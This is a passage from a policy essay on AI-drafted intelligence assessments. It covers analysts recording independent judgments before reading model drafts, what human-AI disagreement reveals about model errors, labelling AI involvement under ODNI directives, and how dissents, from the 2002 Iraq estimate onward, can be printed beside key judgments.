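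Having an analyst form a view before reading the machine's draft is worth the time for key judgments and warnings, where a reader may act on a single word. It is rarely worth it for translations, press summaries or a weekly update whose judgments have not changed. A simple test is whether the text contains a probability word. An accuracy check is enough for "The group's leader gave a speech on Tuesday", but "the speech probably signals an attack" should be reviewed by someone who already had a view.

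Not everyone in the review chain has to give an independent answer. One analyst who follows the subject closely is enough, and a manager who has read none of the reports would only be guessing. Writing down a number and one line of reasons takes about two minutes. If that is too slow for an urgent warning, the office should send the warning and make the comparison afterwards.

### What happens when people and AI answer separately

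The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of combining people with AI on yes-or-no questions. In the usual one, the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. In the other, called a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

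The researchers used ten existing datasets, none involving intelligence, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. They calculated what decision the tree would have produced for every possible pair of people who had answered without AI. Four datasets were about medical diagnosis (skin cancer and colonoscopy), three about online reviews and two about misinformation. The tenth, on whether offenders would be rearrested, was the only one about the future.

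The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. At similar rates, an office that publishes ten key judgments a week would need another reader for two to five of them.

Four of the datasets also included people who saw an explanation with the AI's advice, which is closer to reading an AI draft. Across 16 such comparisons, the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task, little better than chance, so a second reader couldn't usefully settle anything.

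The gain came from overruling more of the people who disagreed with the AI, including many who were right. When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, people who received the advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the independent second reader sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who received the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second reader backed them only 47% of the time. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so there were more good corrections to accept than bad ones to reject.

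The tie-break improved average accuracy but overruled a correct human about half the time. An agency can adopt the separate answers and the second reader without treating the second reader's vote as final. The analyst's reasons should stay in the record even if the vote goes against her, because her objection matters most when the AI is wrong.

The study also can't show how much of the gain came from answering first. The tree could use two people's answers, while the advice arrangement used one person's. In the rearrest and deepfake datasets, the people who received advice had already answered on their own, so the comparison there measures the value of the second reader but not of a prior judgment.

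The choice of second reader made a large difference. Berger and colleagues sorted people by how accurate they were without AI. The least accurate third did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the tie. They did about one point worse if the tie-breaker was as weak as they were. An office with one excellent specialist should probably reserve her time for the disagreements.

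### What the disagreements are worth

A worked example shows why an agency would want to know about disagreements at all. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the model is right 85% of the time and the analyst 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, which means the analyst is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the model gets wrong. Over 1,000 questions, the results would be:

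| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 595 | 255 | 850 |
| **Model wrong** | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The analyst and the model disagree on 360 of the 1,000 questions, and the model is wrong on 105 of those, or 29%. They agree on the other 640, and both are wrong on 45 of those, or 7%. The model is therefore about four times as likely to be wrong when the analyst disagrees with it, so disagreement is a warning even though the model is much more accurate than the analyst overall.

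Suppose the analyst drops 60% of her disagreements after reading the finished drafts, because they fall below her dissent threshold or because she no longer trusts her own view. If she drops good and bad objections at the same rate, 216 disagreements disappear, including 63 in which the model was wrong. A reader now sees 856 apparent agreements, of which 108 are wrong. The error rate among apparent agreements has risen from 7% to about 13%, and the reader can't tell this from the products.

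If she mostly dropped her weakest objections, the damage would be smaller. Her prior judgments would show whether she did, because they would record all 360 disagreements, including those she didn't raise.

### The case for following the more accurate model

An obvious objection is that the model is right in 255 of the 360 disagreements in the example, so an agency that knew nothing else should side with it every time. The objection may get stronger, since Berger and colleagues list geopolitical forecasting among the fields where AI now matches or outperforms people.

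The arithmetic partly supports the objection. People in the study accepted 34% of the AI's good corrections and rejected 80% of its bad ones. If the analyst made the final decision and treated the model's answers the same way, she would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the model alone. A prior judgment could make this worse by giving her a position to defend.

A tie-break does not rescue her if the second reader is no better than she is. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *p* the analyst's, *d* the share of questions on which they disagree and *t* the second reader's accuracy on those. The tree's accuracy is then:

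*pm* + *td*

With *t* at 70%, the tree's accuracy is 0.595 + 0.252, or 84.7%, slightly below the model alone. The tree is more accurate than the model once the second reader is right in more than about 71% of disputed cases. With *t* at 80%, it reaches 88.3%. A specialist who reads both sets of reasons and goes back to the sources could plausibly do that well, but nobody has measured this with intelligence analysts.

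Despite this objection, an analyst who is wrong more often than the model can still be the best available guide to the model's errors. Of the model's 150 errors, 105 are among the 360 questions on which the two disagreed. If the agency instead rechecked 360 questions at random, it would expect to find only 54 errors.

The 85% is also an average over past questions, so it may not apply to a group that replaced its leaders last month, or to a file in which an adversary has planted false reports. An agency can only learn that its model is right 85% of the time, and its analysts 70%, if it records the analysts' answers before they read the model's. Otherwise, it would be comparing the model with analysts who had already seen its answer.

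As models improve, the procedure takes more work to find each error. If the model is right 95% of the time and the analyst is the same, disagreements fall only from 360 to 320, but the model is wrong in just 35 of them. The agency would have to investigate about nine disagreements to find one model error, up from three or four. That is probably not worth the effort for a minor judgment, but nine careful checks still seem reasonable before an ambassador decides whether to keep families at a post.

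### When the analyst and the model make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the analyst and the model make errors independently, which is seldom true because they read many of the same reports. If the armed group has fed an informant a false story, both may believe it, and their agreement will not show that the story is true.

The next table keeps the two accuracy rates at 85% and 70% and changes only how often the analyst and the model are both wrong.

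| Both wrong, per 1,000 questions | Disagreements | Model wrong when they disagree | Model wrong when they agree | Share of the model's errors that disagreements expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (independent errors) | 360 | 29% | 7% | 70% |
| 90 | 270 | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| 150 (the maximum) | 150 | 0% | 18% | 0% |

In the last row, the analyst makes every mistake the model makes, plus some of her own. She is therefore wrong whenever she disagrees with the model, and her agreement adds very little.

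The study of independent answers contains slight evidence that people and AI tend to err on the same cases. Its rounded averages imply that both were wrong in roughly 10% of cases, compared with about 7% if their errors were independent. Averaging easy tasks with hard ones may explain some of the gap. The formula the researchers used to explain the results assumes independence.

Reading the model's draft first adds another source of shared error, because anchoring and automation bias pull the analyst toward the draft's conclusions. Recording a judgment before reading the draft removes this source, but the analyst and the model can still make the same errors because they share evidence. To reduce those errors, the analyst needs something the model lacked, such as a conversation with the officer who runs the source, or reporting too sensitive to load into the system.

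### Marking who reached each judgment

To use this information, readers need to know who wrote each judgment and whether anyone reached the same conclusion without seeing it. When a model writes a judgment, the published sentence looks the same whether the analyst had already recorded that conclusion in her own words or merely accepted the model's.

An agency could cover the main possibilities with three short labels. The right-hand column uses the figures from the independent case above.

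| Label | What happened | Chance that the judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted, independently reached | An analyst recorded the same answer before opening the draft | 7% |
| AI-drafted, accepted | Reviewers read the model's answer and let it stand | 15%, if they approve everything |
| Analyst alone | An analyst reached the judgment without AI | 30% |

The last row shows that labeling a judgment as human doesn't mean it is better. With these numbers, a reader should trust an accepted AI judgment more than one from an analyst working alone, and an independently reached judgment most.

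Current American rules cover part of this. ICD 505 requires a notice when the agencies' own AI produced or "substantially influenced" intelligence data, though a watermark can be enough. ODNI lets agencies omit the notice to protect sources and methods, or for operational or security reasons. The directive also says that personnel must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings, so the rules expressly allow an analyst to overrule a draft.

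The notice requirement has gaps, however. The directive doesn't define how much influence counts as substantial, and most of it doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who tries out a judgment on a public chatbot may therefore not have to tell the reader, even if the chatbot changed her mind. And an ambassador can't tell from a watermark on a ten-page assessment whether the model wrote the word "unlikely" or tidied the footnotes.

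A separate ODNI standard covers citations. The Federation of American Scientists lists it as ICS 206-01, dated December 2, 2024, and its title refers to publicly available information, commercially available information and open source intelligence. Federal News Network reported that it also includes instructions for officers on citing generative AI systems, and according to MeriTalk it applies to all-source products as well as purely open-source ones. According to a summary by Pangea Research, citations must let readers evaluate what an AI tool contributed, because the model version, prompt and settings can all change the result.

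Those details would help a colleague rerun the model. But the standard treats AI as a source, and an AI draft also contains judgments about what sources' reports mean, such as the significance of a report that men have rented a flat. Even a perfect citation wouldn't show whether the analyst believed such a judgment before the model suggested it. The standard also may not cover AI drafts based on secret reports, because it is about open information.

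McMahon's June 2024 paper, which predates both documents, comes closest to supplying what is missing. He argues that ODNI should amend ICD 203 to make clear who owns the analysis. The existing duty to describe "methodologies" could extend to a note about AI, he says, but analysts may not know where AI has already sorted or selected their material. He therefore focuses on judgments rather than the large volume of data that machines process earlier.

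His proposed addition to the objectivity standard would require analysts who use generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He cites studies in which many knowledge workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, and warns that the same habit in intelligence could be catastrophic.

The accountability rule in ICD 505 determines who must answer for a mistake, but it doesn't include McMahon's proposed requirement that someone reach the judgment independently. His wording would be hard to enforce by itself, because any reviewer can say she relied on her own judgment, and after reading a well-argued draft she can explain its reasoning fluently. A time-stamped record of her judgment from before she read the draft would give an inspector something to check.

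### Several offices, one model

Labels matter even more in coordination, where agreement between offices normally makes a judgment look stronger. Suppose three offices each ask the same model a question and accept its answer, "no attack". They will appear to have reached the same judgment, when they have only declined to object to one model's answer.

The difference is large. If three independent answers were each right 85% of the time and all agreed, the chance that they were wrong would be:

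0.15³ / (0.15³ + 0.85³)

The risk of error is about 0.5%. If all three judgments came from one model that gave the same answer each time, the risk would still be 15%. A reader who treated them as independent would underestimate it by a factor of nearly 30.

Intelligence officers count two reports that trace back to one informant as one report. A shared AI model is harder to notice than a shared informant, because each office may use its own prompt and files, and the drafts may differ enough in wording and emphasis to look like separate work. Using different prompts and files may remove some shared errors, but nobody can tell how many by reading the drafts. Berger and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models reduce the variety of people's ideas and could make what individuals know more alike.

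ICD 505 provides for a central registry of the AI models that intelligence agencies use. Agencies can search each other's entries, apart from some that are exempt. The directive does not require drafts to carry their model's registry entry, but if they did, a coordinator could see at once that three offices had consulted the same model. Different models might still share errors if their developers trained them on similar text, so different registry entries wouldn't prove that the drafts were independent.

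Coordinators would do better to count the judgments analysts recorded before seeing any draft than to count approvals. If an analyst in one office had already recorded "no attack", that is some corroboration, though weaker if she relied on the same reports as the model. If none of the three offices has a prior judgment, the accurate description is that one model reached the conclusion and three offices accepted it.

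### How the procedure fails

The easiest way to defeat the procedure is to write the prior judgment after learning what the draft concludes. A rushed analyst might see the draft on a colleague's screen, or hear its conclusion in a meeting, and then file a matching entry. The record will be false even though its time stamp is correct, because the analyst didn't reach the judgment independently. This is worse than having no record, because the product may then carry a label stating that the analyst did.

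Locking the draft makes it harder for analysts to copy its answer, but they may still have reasons to try. If managers penalize people for wrong prior judgments, analysts will look for the draft's answer first, or enter 50% for everything so that they are never clearly wrong. Managers can avoid some of this by treating the entry as a working note and asking only that it be honest. An unusually high rate of agreement with the drafts is one sign of trouble. In the 85/70 example, agreement could never exceed 85%, even if the analysts' and drafts' errors overlapped as much as possible, so an office that reported 95% would need to explain the figure.

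Labels can fail if they appear on everything. The CIA already uses AI to sort and translate reports, so if "substantially influenced" is read broadly, almost every product could soon need a notice. Readers would then ignore it, as people ignore the standard disclaimer at the bottom of an email.

McMahon's focus on judgments suggests a way to limit this. Agencies could keep the general notice in the source notes and label only the key judgments, where the labels would be few and would differ from line to line. If even that is too much, they should keep the label "AI-drafted, accepted", so the ambassador can see that nobody is known to have reached "unlikely" without first reading it in the AI's draft.

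## Writing the minority view into the assessment

The ambassador could tell from the label "AI-drafted, accepted" that nobody is known to have reached "unlikely" independently, but not that one analyst had read the evidence and reached "likely". The ambassador can learn that only if the assessment itself includes the analyst's view, and in American practice the right to include it belongs mainly to agencies.

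### Who may dissent today

The most formal place for a dissent is a National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body within ODNI, produces these estimates on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies. According to National Journal (2006), an estimate includes the view of any contributing agency that disagrees with the majority on a major conclusion. The dissent may be a footnote, a sentence in the text or a separate box.

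An individual analyst generally has no such right. She can argue with a draft's author and appeal to her manager, but in coordination her agency presents a single position. That restriction was easier to accept when she and her colleagues had reached the position by debating it. If a model writes the first draft, her office may adopt the model's answer before anyone has debated it. In the embassy case, her agency's position is now "unlikely", and other agencies may have no reason to dissent on her behalf.

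Two ODNI clauses seem to help a dissenting analyst. The first, in ICD 203, is that significant differences in judgment should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers". ODNI gives a difference between two agencies as an example, so the clause could also cover a difference between one analyst and her own office. But ODNI wrote "should" here, although it wrote "must" for the duty to be objective. The clause comes at the end of the standard on how judgments have changed since earlier products, and ODNI does not specify there who has to tell the customer, or where in the text.

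ICD 505 lets personnel "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings, but only "when appropriate", which ODNI does not define in that clause. The directive also requires agencies to tell users how to give feedback on an AI system's performance and report concerns about biased output. Those reports go to oversight offices and the officials who manage AI, and readers of an assessment never see them.

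An agency could therefore follow both clauses and still publish "unlikely" with no sign of disagreement. Suppose the analyst is allowed to challenge the AI's finding, as ICD 505 requires, and her manager considers her view but keeps the draft. He can say that customers don't need to hear about differences inside one office. Her right to reject a finding helps only if her superiors agree with her, so she also needs a right to have the reader see the disagreement when they don't.

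ODNI's AI directive also requires that AI be designed, "when relevant", so that personnel can adhere to ICD 203. A drafting tool whose template has no place for a dissent arguably makes that harder, so she can cite this requirement to argue for one.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

The best-known American dissent shows how much can go wrong even when an agency makes full use of its right to disagree. In October 2002, days before Congress voted on authorizing war with Iraq, the National Intelligence Council completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the council's *Key Judgments* (2002), Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". Most agencies thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program around December 1998, when UN inspectors left. They based much of their case on Iraq's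 attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. But it did not find "a compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive program, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. INR thought the tubes were far more likely meant for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large number of tubes, the way the Iraqis had tested them and their unusual lack of secrecy. It also relied on experts at the Department of Energy, who had concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges.

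INR was not the only dissenter, and the estimate's authors placed the dissents in several ways:

| Who disagreed | About what | Where the dissent stood |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | The tubes were probably not for the nuclear program | One sentence in parentheses, in the same bullet point as the judgment |
| Air Force intelligence | Iraq's drones were not mainly for chemical or biological attack | Its own bullet point, just below the judgments on drones |
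| INR | The evidence did not establish a full nuclear program | Two paragraphs at the end of the key judgments, with a pointer from the first paragraph |
| INR | Claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" | Page 84, in an annex (the claims were on page 24) |

The document was 92 pages long and its key judgments began on page 5, so most of these dissents were hard to miss. The exception was INR's doubt about African uranium, which appeared 60 pages after the claim.

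The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the estimate's five-page summary. When the newspaper The Hill asked senators in 2007, 22 of those who had been in office in 2002 said they had read the whole estimate, but by then it was embarrassing to admit not having read it. A member who read only the summary could still have seen INR's main dissent, but nobody can say how many did or whether it changed any votes.

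The public version of the estimate, an unclassified White Paper, gave readers less information. The CIA released it about a week before the vote. In a 2004 chapter titled *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the White Paper's key judgments omitted many of the estimate's caveats and some references to agencies' alternative views. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) also compared the two texts and found that the White Paper left out the dissents by Energy, the Air Force and INR and used phrases such as "most analysts assess". A careful reader could infer from "most" that some analysts disagreed, but not which agency they worked for or why they disagreed.

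The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that the dissent on uranium was also missing from several later classified reports, including the CIA's analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration to the UN.

A presidential commission later concluded, in a report available on GovInfo, that the estimate's main assessments, nuclear and otherwise, "were all wrong". INR had been right to doubt the nuclear case, but it did not dissent on chemical or biological weapons. The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still thought the nuclear program was under way. Their record supports printing a dissent's reasoning as well as its conclusion, since a reader may find one part convincing and another not.

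The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change their judgments. INR was able to write what it thought. Its view got lost later, when officials read selectively and other authors shortened or reused the text.

### The Dissent Channel and the British alternative

The State Department also has a procedure for individual employees, the Dissent Channel, which it set up in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that they could send disagreements about foreign policy to the department's leaders. Under the department's long-standing rules, US citizen employees at home and abroad can use it without a supervisor's approval. The policy planning staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and must normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid reprisals and make them grounds for discipline.

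An intelligence agency could adopt the duty to reply. If the colleague who approved the embassy draft had to answer the analyst in writing, he would need to find out why the draft left out the rented flat. Two months is too long to wait for a reply about a 60-day forecast, so the agency might give him one working day.

But the Dissent Channel is for disagreements about policy rather than about intelligence judgments, and its messages are internal. In July 2021, 23 officials at the US embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Members of a House committee could not read the cable until 2023, after the committee threatened to hold the secretary of state in contempt. The officials received a reply, but people outside the department could not weigh their warning before the government fell.

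British practice puts more weight on agreement. The Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of intelligence chiefs and senior officials from other departments, issues assessments that its members have agreed on, without footnotes for those who disagree. This gives members a reason to keep arguing until they settle a point, and it gives ministers one answer they can use. But a committee can also reach agreement by choosing vaguer words, and then ministers can't tell whether its members actually agreed on the question.

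Such a system can also keep a specialist's objection within his own department. In September 2002 Brian Jones, who led a team of British defense analysts working on chemical and biological weapons, wrote a memo objecting that the government's planned public dossier on Iraq overstated the evidence. The memo did not reach the committee. His superiors were relying partly on a secret report that his team had not been allowed to see, and MI6 later withdrew that report as unreliable. Lord Butler's official review of 2004 recommended that the agencies look again at how they expressed minority views and uncertainty, though it did not call for American-style footnotes.

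AI drafts weaken the main argument for the British method. Agreement is valuable when people with different evidence have argued for hours and reached the same judgment. If a committee starts from one model's text and nobody objects, its members can agree in ten minutes without testing the judgment.

### Who may file, and over how large a difference

Limiting dissent to agencies has advantages. Officials know roughly how to weigh the view of INR or the Department of Energy, and an agency that has to put its name to an objection is less likely to raise a weak one. But an agency can dissent only from a position that isn't its own. In the embassy case, the AI draft has become the agency's position, so the analyst has no agency to sponsor the opposing view.

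A reasonable rule would let any analyst file a dissent if she covers the subject and recorded her judgment before opening the draft. The second condition excludes people who take a position only after learning which side is winning. Some managers would also want a colleague to co-sign. That would stop some eccentric objections, but it would also stop the embassy analyst, whose colleagues have all accepted the draft. A better safeguard is a second reader who checks that the disagreement is real and that the cited reports exist, but doesn't have to agree with her.

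The assessment should identify the dissenting analyst by her experience rather than by name, for instance as "an analyst who has covered the group for six years". Her name is useful to colleagues who want to question her and to anyone who wants to punish her, but an ambassador reading the assessment has little need for it.

How far apart should two judgments be before the reader hears about it? Ideally, far enough to change what the reader does. Suppose moving the families costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the attack came. Moving them is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of an attack, so the ambassador should act when:

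*p* > *C*/*L*

If *C* is half of *L*, the ambassador should move the families if the analyst's 60% is right but not if the draft's "unlikely" is right, so the dissent could change the decision. If *C* is a tenth of *L*, the ambassador should move them either way, and the dissent doesn't affect the decision. But analysts seldom know *C* or *L*, and ICD 203 directs them to keep their judgments independent of policy preferences, so they need a cruder test of whether a dissent matters.

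A minimum difference of 20 percentage points would be more consistent than counting probability bands, because the bands have different widths. Estimates of 44% and 56% are only 12 points apart but fall two bands apart, as "unlikely" and "likely". Estimates of 21% and 44% are 23 points apart, yet both are "unlikely". To use a percentage-point minimum, the drafting system would have to give its estimate as a number as well as a word.

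A purely numerical test would have excluded INR, which gave no probability. INR objected that the evidence could not support the majority's conclusion, and added that Iraq "may be" pursuing a full program. An analyst should therefore also be able to file a dissent if she thinks the draft claims more than its evidence allows, even if she has no probability of her own.

### What each side has to prove

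Reviewers tend to ask for more evidence from the person who wants to change a finished text. The embassy draft calls a source unreliable, and the analyst disagrees, citing two of the source's earlier reports that proved right. If she has to produce those reports, the colleague who approved the draft should have to produce evidence that the source is unreliable.

An agency could use the same short form for the analyst and the approver. Each would give a probability, the two or three reports that matter most, and an event that would change their mind. The analyst can copy most of this from her prior judgment. The approver may need half an hour, because he has to work out why the draft reaches its conclusion, and an office under pressure will resent the delay. But he is already accountable for the judgment under ICD 505, and he can't really answer for it without knowing what the form asks for.

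One argument for asking more of the dissenter is that the model may have the better record, as in the earlier example, where the model was right 85% of the time and the analyst 70%. Other things being equal, that gives a reader good reason to believe the draft over the dissent, and the agency could print both records if it has them. But it does little to justify keeping the dissent from the reader, because the model in that example is still wrong in 29% of their disagreements.

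Equal treatment doesn't require the analyst to prove that an attack is coming. INR argued that the other agencies had failed to show that Iraq had a nuclear program, without proving that it had none. Analysts should be able to enter that kind of dissent on the form.

### Beside the judgment or at the end

The 2002 estimate is a useful comparison because it put one dissent beside the judgment it disputed and another at the end. Energy's dissent was hard to overlook because it shared a bullet point with the judgment, but it was a single sentence with no reasons. INR had two paragraphs at the end to explain its view, but readers who stopped early would have seen only a pointer to that view, without its content.

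Putting the dissent beside the judgment interrupts the text, and ODNI wants products to present a clear main message up front. This placement also gives one person's view nearly as much prominence as a position that several offices support. Putting dissents at the end avoids both problems, but officials often don't read that far.

The best compromise is probably to put a short dissent right after the judgment, so that the main message can still come first. About 80 words is enough for the analyst to give a probability, her main reasons and what would change her mind. If she needs more space, a longer explanation can go at the end.

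### Who may change or remove a dissent

Managers who can delete a dissent can remove the evidence that anyone opposed the AI draft they approved. But if they can't change dissents at all, they may have to publish one that exposes a source or repeats another. A workable rule would let only the author withdraw a dissent or change its meaning. Managers could remove details too sensitive for the product's classification, as long as they leave a line telling readers that a fuller version exists elsewhere. The agency's ombuds could settle disputes about whether a cut was necessary.

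If a dissenting analyst changes jobs before anyone resolves the disagreement, her dissent should stay with the judgment until the agency issues a new assessment on the subject. ICD 203 already calls for that assessment to explain how its judgments have changed, and the explanation could include whether new evidence has settled the dispute.

Even small edits can do damage by removing the only sign that a sentence is an opinion. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the classified estimate on Iraq opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, but the White Paper left out "We judge that". Officials told Senate staff that they had removed such references "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper would represent the whole government.

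Language models also make edits of this kind. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, one cut "perhaps" from a student's essay. Some analysts would still welcome help with a dissent they have to write in 20 minutes. They can get it fairly safely if the software only marks possible errors and they make each correction themselves. Software should not rewrite a dissent after the analyst has signed it.

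People should decide whether a dissent's argument deserves space, though software can reasonably check that the form is complete and the citations are real. An office that receives too many dissents may be tempted to have a model rank them by strength and pass on only the best. The model would be quick, and it might be good at spotting an objection that misquotes a report. But if it wrote "unlikely" because it gave little weight to a source, it is liable to give a low score to a dissent that relies on that source. Its scores are least trustworthy where the model is wrong, and those are the dissents most worth reading. A different model would help only if it didn't share the mistake.

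### Summaries and briefings

Many officials never see the full assessment. They may get a paragraph in a daily summary or a minute with a briefer, and some may ask a chatbot to summarize the document. Any of these can easily leave out a dissent placed in a footnote or annex.

The simplest protection is a rule that anyone who repeats the judgment must repeat the dissent. The dissenter should write a one-line version herself. In the embassy case, her view might add 14 words to the daily summary: "An attack on the embassy within 60 days is unlikely, though one specialist judges it likely because group members have rented a flat nearby."

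Briefers will object that they can't qualify every sentence, and that an official with one minute wants an answer. They have a point about minor judgments. For a warning, though, a clause mentioning the dissent takes about five seconds to say and gives the official an obvious thing to ask about. Public versions are harder, because the reasons for a dissent may be secret. The White Paper could still have said that State Department analysts did not find the nuclear case compelling, without revealing how anyone learned about the tubes.

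### The embassy judgment with its dissent

Put together, these choices might produce the following text. The details are invented, and the drafting system has given its estimate as 35%.

> *Key judgment 1 (AI-drafted, accepted).* The group is unlikely (35%) to attack the embassy in the next 60 days. Police arrested two members last week, and the group needs time to replace them. Our confidence is moderate because we have few reports on the group's plans. We would raise our estimate if members began watching the embassy's gates. *Dissent.* An analyst who has covered the group for six years judges that an attack in the same period is likely (60%). Members have rented a flat near the embassy, and the majority does not account for this report. A source whose two earlier reports proved right has described an attack plan. She thinks the arrests set the group back about two weeks. She would lower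 her estimate if the members moved out of the flat.

The dissent is 75 words long. The difference of 25 points passes the 20-point test, and both sides say what would change their minds. The text keeps the confidence level out of the sentence that gives the likelihood, as ICD 203 requires. "We" needs the label beside it because a reader would otherwise assume that a group of analysts had worked out the 35% themselves.

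The ambassador now knows that the disagreement is mostly about the flat and the source. Security staff can find out who is using the flat, perhaps within a day, and the ambassador can keep the families indoors in the meantime. If the assessment had included only the word "unlikely", nobody at the embassy would have known to check the flat.

### Whether dissents would bury the reader

If every analyst can file, an assessment could fill up with objections, and busy readers might learn to skip them all. The earlier example suggests that this is a serious risk. The analyst and the model disagreed on 36% of questions. If every disagreement became a dissent, and disagreements on different judgments were unrelated, the share of assessments with five key judgments that carried at least one dissent would be:

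1 − 0.64⁵

That is about 89%. Readers would soon treat a dissent as a normal feature of the page.

If instead only one disagreement in four passed the tests above, dissents would accompany 9% of key judgments, and about 38% of assessments would have at least one. At 75 words each, dissents would add an average of 34 words to an assessment. Analysts with the same objection can also share a dissent, and disputes about style can stay in the review comments.

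The stricter rule has a drawback. Out of 1,000 judgments, 90 would carry a dissent. If the tests admitted good and bad objections at the same rate, the model would be wrong in about 26 of those 90 and in 124 of the other 910. The error rate for judgments without a dissent would therefore be 14%, barely better than the overall rate of 15%. Readers should look harder at a judgment with a printed dissent, but should not take much comfort from the absence of one. The agency should keep the disagreements it doesn't print so that it can later check whether its tests excluded the wrong ones.

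The Iraq estimate suggests that readers miss dissents more because the document is long than because it contains many of them. It had only a few dissents on the key judgments, yet most members of Congress did not read the one on page 84. Nobody appears to have measured how many dissents officials will read before they start skipping them, so an agency should begin with a strict test and relax it if readers can cope.

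### Where a formal dissent can still appear

Agencies need joint documents to record their disagreements with one another, and the NIC has recently had trouble producing them. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered the council to move to her headquarters, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Gabbard moves production of President's Daily Brief from CIA* (2025). *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, Reuters, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the NIC the same year. Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI* traces the dispute largely to a task force Gabbard had set up. The CIA accused the task force of bypassing the usual rules for sharing and declassifying intelligence, and ODNI officials accused the CIA of blocking the task force's access.

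The withdrawal mattered because the council had relied heavily on the CIA for analysis of subjects such as Iran and Russia. *‘Little lily pads’*, the Straits Times version of the Reuters story, reports that the CIA still shared intelligence with the council and worked with it on some reports. But CIA analysts concentrated on their own assessments, and two people familiar with the matter said the council's production had slowed.

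Staff cuts followed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reports that by July 2026 ODNI had lost about 200 people since June 1 and was little more than half its size at the start of 2025. About 20 people had left the NIC or lost their posts there, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe. The council's top official was on administrative leave. Mint's *US Intelligence layoffs* reports that Bill Pulte, the acting director, announced another round of cuts on July 28 but did not specify which positions would go.

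Formal dissent between agencies depends on such officers to circulate the draft, collect the objections and find a place for them. It also depends on the council taking up the subject. Five current and former officials told Reuters that none of the NIC's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. If INR disagrees with the CIA about that war, it can write its own assessment, but it has no joint text to attach a dissent to. An official then has to obtain both documents and notice that they conflict. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters that under these conditions "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to".

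The CIA disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Liz Lyons, told Reuters that the agency "participates fully" in providing assessments through the NIC and the President's Daily Brief, the daily intelligence summary that ODNI oversees. An ODNI official said that the council's output had stayed close to "historic trendlines". Both statements could be true even if the CIA did stop co-authoring, since an agency can comment on assessments it doesn't help to write, and a normal total could include few assessments on the most disputed subjects. The CIA has itself treated bypassing the NIC as a fault. Its July 2025 review of the intelligence assessment that followed the 2016 election listed "marginalization of the National Intelligence Council" among the procedural anomalies (CIA, 2025).

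The situation has improved somewhat since the summer. One US intelligence official told Banco and Landay that the CIA had resumed co-authoring some NIC assessments in recent months. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August, wants to return ODNI to its traditional functions, including coordination between the agencies, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*. In early November he was asking some former staff to return, mainly people on loan from other agencies whom ODNI had sent back, according to NBC News reporting cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

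It is too early to tell how far the repair will go. *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Clayton was confirmed, current and former officials said he would most likely oversee the office as it became obsolete. The article also says that CIA director John Ratcliffe was already effectively the president's top intelligence adviser. The CIA has also announced plans for AI to help draft key judgments. If more of what officials read comes from the CIA alone, fewer AI-drafted judgments will go through a process in which another agency can formally dissent. An analyst would then need to be able to record her dissent in her own agency's assessment, whether or not the NIC takes up the question.

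## Requiring alternatives that someone believes

ICD 203 calls for analysis of alternatives, so even an assessment with no dissent has a place for other possible answers. A manager who would rather not print the embassy analyst's dissent can tell her that the draft has already considered an attack. Even if he is right, the ambassador won't know that a specialist expects one.

### What the law and the directive ask for

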